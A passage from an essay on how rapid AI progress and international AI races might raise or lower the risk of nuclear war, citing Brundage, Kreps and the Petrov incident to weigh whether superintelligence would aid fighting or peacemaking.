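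Leaders might also have too little time to understand what was changing. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* points out that during very rapid progress, people may not grasp the strategic implications of the newest technology, let alone of what will arrive within a year. Miles Brundage, in the volume with Fearon's chapter, sees a danger in the speed of the race itself, because it gives companies and countries a reason to cut corners on safety. In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race might be safer than a long period of uncertainty about rivals' AI. Her argument depends on rivals being open with each other, but a race gives them a strong reason to be secretive.

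The extrapolation from today's AI is weakest for judgment. Petrov reasoned that a real American attack wouldn't begin with only a handful of missiles. A superintelligence should be better at that kind of reasoning, and it might also spot a forged recording. Anyone who assumes that superintelligence would be brilliant at fighting has to explain why it wouldn't be just as good at preventing fights, or why nobody would use it for that. Perhaps the best explanation is that a government can attack on its own but needs its rival's cooperation to make peace.
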